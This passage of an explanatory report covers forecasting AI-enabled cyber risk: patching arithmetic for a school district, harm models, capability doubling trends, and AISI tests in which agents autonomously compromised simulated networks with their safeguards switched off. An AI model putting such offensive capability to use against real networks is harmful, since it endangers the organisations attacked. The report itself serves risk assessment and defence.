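A school may not need the strongest model to sort alerts. The university's agent used an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters on a single machine. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, an open-weight model with only 9 billion parameters scored almost as well as GPT-4.1 when both used the improved design. Design seems to matter more than the choice of model for this work, which helps schools that can buy a well-designed product.

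Computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle. The five older designs processed about 5,000 to 33,000 tokens per alert, which would cost 3 to 17 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. A school with 100 alerts a day would pay roughly $900 to $6,100 a year, much less than a second administrator's salary. A finished product would cost more because its maker has to connect it to the school's systems and support it.

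An agent may be easier to get than a new employee, since the executives in Crowley's survey say that technology budgets move faster than approvals for new staff. Buying one can still take a long time. If a district approves new software once a year, a product released at a random time waits six months on average. Open-weight models may need only four months to catch up, and an attacker can download a new one the day it comes out.

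### Ten saved hours and one locked door

Suppose a district's only administrator works 40 hours a week, with 15 spent on alerts, 19 on helping staff and 6 on installing updates. Four updates arrive each week and each takes two hours, so the administrator finishes three and the backlog grows by one each week. An agent then cuts the alert work to five hours. If all ten saved hours go to updates, the administrator can install eight a week and starts to clear the backlog.

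About once a month, an update arrives for the parents' portal, the only system that attackers can reach from the internet. Installing it takes the portal offline, which the superintendent allows on one evening every 30 days. The administrator has always reserved that evening for the portal, so the agent doesn't get these updates installed any sooner. The last column of the table shows what happens if the superintendent allows one evening every week.

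| | Before the agent | With the agent | With the agent and weekly evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates there is time for each week | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Backlog of updates | Grows by 1 a week | Shrinks by 4 a week | Shrinks by 4 a week |
| Average wait for a portal update | 15 days | 15 days | 3.5 days |
| Chance that the portal is still unpatched after 4 days | 87% | 87% | 43% |

The agent saves the administrator a quarter of the week but leaves the portal as exposed as before. Reserving one evening a week for patching halves the chance that the portal is still unpatched four days after a patch is released. If the superintendent agreed in advance that the portal could go offline the same night for any flaw attackers were already exploiting, the administrator could fix most of these flaws within a day of the patch's release.

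The saved hours still protect the district in other ways. With the other computers up to date, an intruder who gets in through the portal can reach fewer of them, and the agent may detect the intrusion sooner. The administrator could also use the time to move the portal to a hosting company, which would then install the updates, so the district would no longer have to find an evening for them. If the move takes 80 hours, the agent frees enough time for it in eight weeks.

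## Forecasting AI-enabled cyber risk

If the superintendent allows weekly patching, the chance that the district's portal is still unpatched after four days falls from 87% to 43%. That isn't yet a forecast of harm, because the district's losses also depend on how many attackers try the portal and what they do once they get in. A simple forecast estimates each of these separately and multiplies them:

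*H* = *A* × *T* × *E* × *C*

Here *A* is the number of capable attackers in a year, *T* is the number of targets each one tries, *E* is the chance that a target is still exposed when the attacker gets to it, and *C* is the chance that access leads to harm. *H* is the expected number of harmful intrusions. Multiplying *H* by the average loss per intrusion gives the expected loss.

| Term | Best evidence | Main weakness |
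|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | Tests of novices and agents; accounts that AI companies ban | Nobody counts attackers, and the tests lack defenders |
| Targets tried by each | Decoy systems; files that attackers leave exposed | Decoys imitate few kinds of software, and careful attackers hide their files |
| Chance of exposure | Patching records; internet scans | Forgotten machines are missing |
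| Chance that access leads to harm | Investigations of break-ins | Victims notice and report only some cases |
| Loss per case | Surveys; insurance claims | A few huge losses can outweigh all the others |

The number of capable attackers is probably the hardest to estimate. If novices with agents can exploit many unpatched systems, as Sperisen and colleagues concluded, the number could grow greatly without anyone learning to hack. The number also depends on which models attackers can run privately. According to AISI, the best open-weight models now trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The cyber capabilities of today's closed models are therefore a rough guide to what anyone will be able to run in about half a year.

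The share of published flaws that attackers exploit, about 1.4%, doesn't measure any of these terms, because it counts flaws and not victims.

### A tenfold rise in attempts

The example below uses invented numbers. Agents double the number of capable attackers and let each one try five times as many targets, so attempts rise tenfold. Defenders use agents too, which halves the chance that a target is still exposed. In the last column, defenders also get better at stopping intruders who are already inside.

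| | Before agents | Same chance of harm | Lower chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Targets tried by each | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of exposure | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that access leads to harm | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Harmful intrusions | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Loss at $100,000 per case | $50 million | $250 million | $100 million |

Harmful intrusions grow fivefold even though defenders halve exposure, because attempts rise by more than exposure falls. To cancel out the extra attempts, defenders would have to cut exposure to 1%, or cut it to 5% and also lower the chance of harm to 1%.

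A forecaster wouldn't know any of these changes exactly. Suppose attempts could rise by a factor of 3 to 30, exposure could fall to between 30% and 80% of its old level, and the chance of harm could fall to as little as 20% of its old level or not fall at all. The change in harmful intrusions could then be anything from an 82% fall to a 24-fold rise. Attempts contribute the most to this range, followed by the chance of harm. Better patching data would narrow it the least, although researchers measure patching better than the other terms.

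Multiplying averages can also give the wrong total because the terms are related: attackers look for exposed targets. Suppose half of all organizations patch quickly and half slowly, and exposure falls from 4% to 1% among the quick ones and from 16% to 9% among the slow ones. Average exposure falls from 10% to 5%, as in the table. But if agents scan for weak targets and attackers then aim 90% of their attempts at the slow organizations, the average attempt has an 8.2% chance of finding an exposed target. There are then 4,100 harmful intrusions instead of 2,500, nearly all of them at organizations that patch slowly.

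Attack speed also links the terms, because an attacker who strikes four days after a patch is released finds more exposed machines than one who strikes after a month, even if defenders patch at the same pace as before.

Other links reduce the total. Newcomers may be worse at turning access into money, so adding attackers could lower the average chance of harm. And if each of the 2,000 attackers has time to extort only one victim a year, there can be at most 2,000 extortion cases a year, however many systems they break into.

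A single flaw in popular software can expose thousands of organizations at once. An average of 2,500 harmful intrusions a year could therefore mean roughly 2,500 every year, or 25,000 in one year of a decade and none in the other nine. An insurer could cover 2,500 a year from its yearly premiums but might not survive 25,000 in a single year.

### How long a task agents can complete

Forecasters often track AI progress with time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need. Researchers run the agent on many tasks with known or estimated human times and fit a curve of success rate against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for example, Claude Sonnet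 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

Published estimates of the doubling time for cyber task horizons range from 4.7 to 9.8 months. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) put the 50% horizon of the best models in June 2025 at 6 minutes, doubling about every 5 months. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. It also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about 3 hours.

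Peters' trend would have predicted a time horizon of only about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Progress may have sped up, but much of the tenfold difference from Lyptus's result probably comes from the tests. Peters gave models a single attempt, while Lyptus allowed them two million tokens and tested ten security professionals. A time horizon therefore means little unless the test conditions are reported with it.

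The forecast depends just as much on the choice of trend. If the horizon starts at 3 hours, after two years it reaches 16 hours with a doubling time of 9.8 months and 56 hours with a doubling time of 5.7 months.

The tests are also too easy to measure the newest models. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell from these tests where the model would start to fail. AISI doesn't offer its fitted curve as a prediction.

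Larger simulated networks are now more informative. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching.

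GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should be able to do the same between January and April 2027. This helps forecast who could attack a fairly secure network, though the lag may be longer for a task this hard.

Even a correct forecast of the horizon wouldn't predict losses. Suppose an expert could carry out half of all profitable attacks in less than 4 hours each and 90% in less than 16. Quadrupling the horizon from 4 hours to 16 would then increase the number of attacks an agent can do by only 80%, and quadrupling it again would add at most another 11%. After that, longer horizons would matter mainly for attacks on well-defended targets, since agents could already carry out the attacks that work on a neglected school server.

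AI agents that can complete longer tasks increase the number of attackers, but they also help people find and fix flaws, which can lower exposure. They help much less when a district is waiting for permission to take its portal offline.

### Models built from expert estimates

The most detailed published attempt to estimate the whole chain is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting in, running code and moving to other computers.

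There is little data on how AI changes these numbers, so Murray and colleagues asked experts. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The experts considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses through internet-facing software. Of the nine scenarios, it is the closest to an attack on a school portal.

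For each factor, the experts saw a series of increasingly hard benchmark tasks and, for each task, estimated the factor's value if AI could solve it. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. One scenario required 50 such sets of estimates from each expert.

Murray and colleagues then turned the answers into probability distributions and drew thousands of random values from them, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. In each draw, they took the values for all factors from the same expert, which kept a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method, which its developers also intend for other dangers, such as biological weapons.

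Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, because estimating all of them would have taken too long. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated the other eight by playing five invented experts. In the one scenario that both the humans and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage in dollars were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if two of these three quantities are 70% lower, the total risk is 11 times smaller. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

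In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. It fell for espionage by top states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, and partly to the width of their estimates. For quantities, the average in these models is

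*mean* = (*lowest* + 4 × *likeliest* + *highest*) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI has a lowest value of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 105, for a mean of 25. If a simulated expert keeps the first two values but lowers the highest to 15, the mean falls to 10, so the estimated risk drops by 60% even though the most likely value hasn't changed.

In the models, AI brings many more attackers and successful attacks to small businesses but only modestly more to large ones, which fits the view that cheap attack labor mainly endangers organizations that attackers used to overlook. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause of the increase in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts predicted that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts. The PaperCut attacker got into 395 organizations in about two days, which casts some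 doubt on this prediction, but it is only one case.

Murray and colleagues left out any response by defenders, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. In the invented example above, leaving out that response would keep exposure at 10%, so harmful intrusions would rise tenfold instead of fivefold. They also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, with no safeguards. Both choices raise the estimates, while the simulated experts' caution lowers them.

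The models are also becoming outdated quickly. Their present-day setting assumed an AI that solves 55% of Cybench, and a second, hypothetical setting assumed one that solves all of it. By February 2026, two months after publication, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of it. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models are more useful for identifying which factor two people disagree about.

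### What experts expect

The National Academies expect AI to favor attackers in the near term because they think attackers' work is easier to speed up than defenders'. They think AI could favor defenders in the long term, if investment and coordination are sustained. Defenders could use AI to watch every layer of a network continuously, and could build software that is safer from the start. The National Academies compare the present to the late 1990s, when organizations connected to the internet much faster than they learned to secure their systems, and security improved only after major incidents led to new practices and rules.

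This account is plausible, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it doesn't define "near term" or include a way to measure the advantage. The National Academies acknowledge that no widely accepted measure exists.

Adkins and colleagues describe four overlapping phases in which defense could catch up. First, AI makes researchers who look for flaws more productive. Second, companies turn this research into a routine operation called VulnOps. Third, software makers find and fix flaws as part of every release. Fourth, organizations find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor. Adkins and colleagues call all of this speculation.

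The first two phases are well under way, as Project Glasswing and the surge in published flaws show, and the third has begun at some large vendors. The fourth is the least tested, but it would help understaffed organizations most, because a school could protect a portal whose maker is slow to fix it or has gone out of business. Adkins and colleagues note that such patches would raise questions about correctness, compatibility and liability, which a school with one administrator would struggle to resolve.

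Lohn doubts that there is a single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Besides nine arguments for each side, Lohn's 2025 paper covers 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict and how each would change at several levels of AI progress, from today's abilities to systems that overcome what now look like hard limits. Lohn lists 44 expected effects, some of which help attackers, some defenders and some neither. The list is useful for checking whether a forecast has left something out. But Lohn doesn't weight the effects, so counting those on each side wouldn't show who benefits more, and describes the individual assessments as preliminary.

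The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats the outcome as partly dependent on choices, including who gets access to the best models. These views conflict less than they seem to, because all of them are consistent with attackers benefiting first and defenders later, and none includes a date for the change.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too cautious. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In AISI tests reported by the end of that month, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step corporate attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. The forecast was wrong for some skills, but not clearly wrong for exploit development, where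 GPT-5.5 remained weaker.

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber benchmarks. Extending the trend line would have put such a model around November. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI was also surprised, having expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer".

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had more success forecasting patches. Around May 2026, its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* urged organizations to prepare for a wave of patches to fix decades of neglected problems. The wave came within months. Oracle released 1,449 fixes in July, and Microsoft released 1,400 in October.

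Forecasts of harm are harder to judge. According to *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), the NCSC considered it almost certain that AI would keep making intrusions more effective and increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats through 2027. The forecast includes no numbers, so almost any increase would confirm it. The data so far are mixed. Google's count of exploited flaws has risen this year, but VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication barely changed.

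In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) presents this as a warning of attacks still to come. The PaperCut campaign followed ten weeks later. But Anthropic had already reported a largely AI-run espionage campaign in November 2025, so the PaperCut campaign was new only in its scale.

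It is too early to tell whether the latest warnings will prove correct. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" within months. He attributed this to attackers' new ability to find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, not to new kinds of attack invented by AI. Martin adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries of flaws. In December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which describes a changed risk for all organizations.

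NCSC's *Cyber chief* includes a forecast that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, or by November 2028. Even with a deadline, the forecast can't be scored until "attack" and "AI-powered" are defined. An "attack" could be a failed login at a water company or a regional blackout, and "AI-powered" could mean that an agent ran the operation or that someone used a chatbot to translate an email.

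Capability has thus tended to arrive earlier than expected, while the predicted surge in harm hasn't clearly appeared. This would make sense if attackers need more than capability, since they still have to find exposed targets and profit from them. But records of harm also lag, because investigators need time to discover break-ins and victims may never report them. The lack of a clear surge in recorded harm is therefore weaker evidence than the jump in test scores.

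### Indicators with clear rules

A useful forecast specifies in advance what will be counted, who will count it and when. The table lists six proposed questions for the next two years. The thresholds are judgment calls, but they are specific enough for two people who disagree to bet on.

| Indicator | Term it informs | Answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models catch up | Capable attackers | By June 30, 2027, AISI reports that an open-weight model solved Zero Energy in at least half of ten or more runs |
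| Agents help novices | Capable attackers | By the end of 2027, a randomized trial with active defenders finds that agents raise novices' success rate by at least 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval entirely above zero |
| Early exploitation grows | Targets tried, indirectly | VulnCheck counts at least 300 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2027, up from about 200 a year earlier |
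| Fixes beat attacks | Chance of exposure | The share of affected machines fixed before first exploitation is higher for flaws added to the KEV catalog in 2028 than in 2027 |
| Break-ins go further | Chance of harm | In the next agent-run campaign with at least 100 identified victims, attackers take full control of at least 10% of them within 30 days, compared with 3% for PaperCut |
| Ransomware reaches ordinary firms | All terms together | In the UK government survey published in 2028, at least 3% of businesses report a ransomware attack, up from 1% in the 2026 edition |

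The fourth indicator is the most relevant to defenders who lack staff, and nobody publishes it yet. To measure it, researchers would have to recruit a random sample of organizations with fewer than 500 employees and record when each affected machine got each fix. The sample has to include neglected machines, so the researchers should scan the networks themselves instead of relying on the owners' lists. They should count machines that never get a fix as unfixed.

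A rule is also needed for whether the date of first exploitation means the first attempt or the first confirmed success. For PHP2Shell, the two dates are about a week apart. Using the first attempt is simpler and matches CISA's practice for the KEV catalog. Investigators often discover later that attacks began earlier than first thought, so the dates should stay open to correction for a year and then be final.

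Zero-days lower the share of affected machines that are fixed before the first attack, no matter how fast organizations patch. Suppose ten exploited flaws each affect 100 machines. Seven are zero-days, so no machines are fixed in time. For the other three, organizations fix 20, 40 and 60 machines before the first attack. The share is 12% for all ten flaws and 40% for the three that were not zero-days. Both numbers should be published, because the first shows how exposed organizations are and changes in the second show whether they are patching faster.

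The indicators are most informative together. If open-weight models catch up and novices succeed with agents but ransomware stays at 1%, either defenders are closing flaws in time or attackers are failing to profit from access, and the fourth and fifth indicators would help show which. If early exploitation and ransomware both rise while patching gets faster, attempts are increasing faster than defense is improving, as in the invented example.

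Some of these questions may never be answered, because AISI could stop using Zero Energy and the trial might never happen. A question with no result should be cancelled. Counting it as a "no" would reward forecasters for predicting that nobody will measure the risk.
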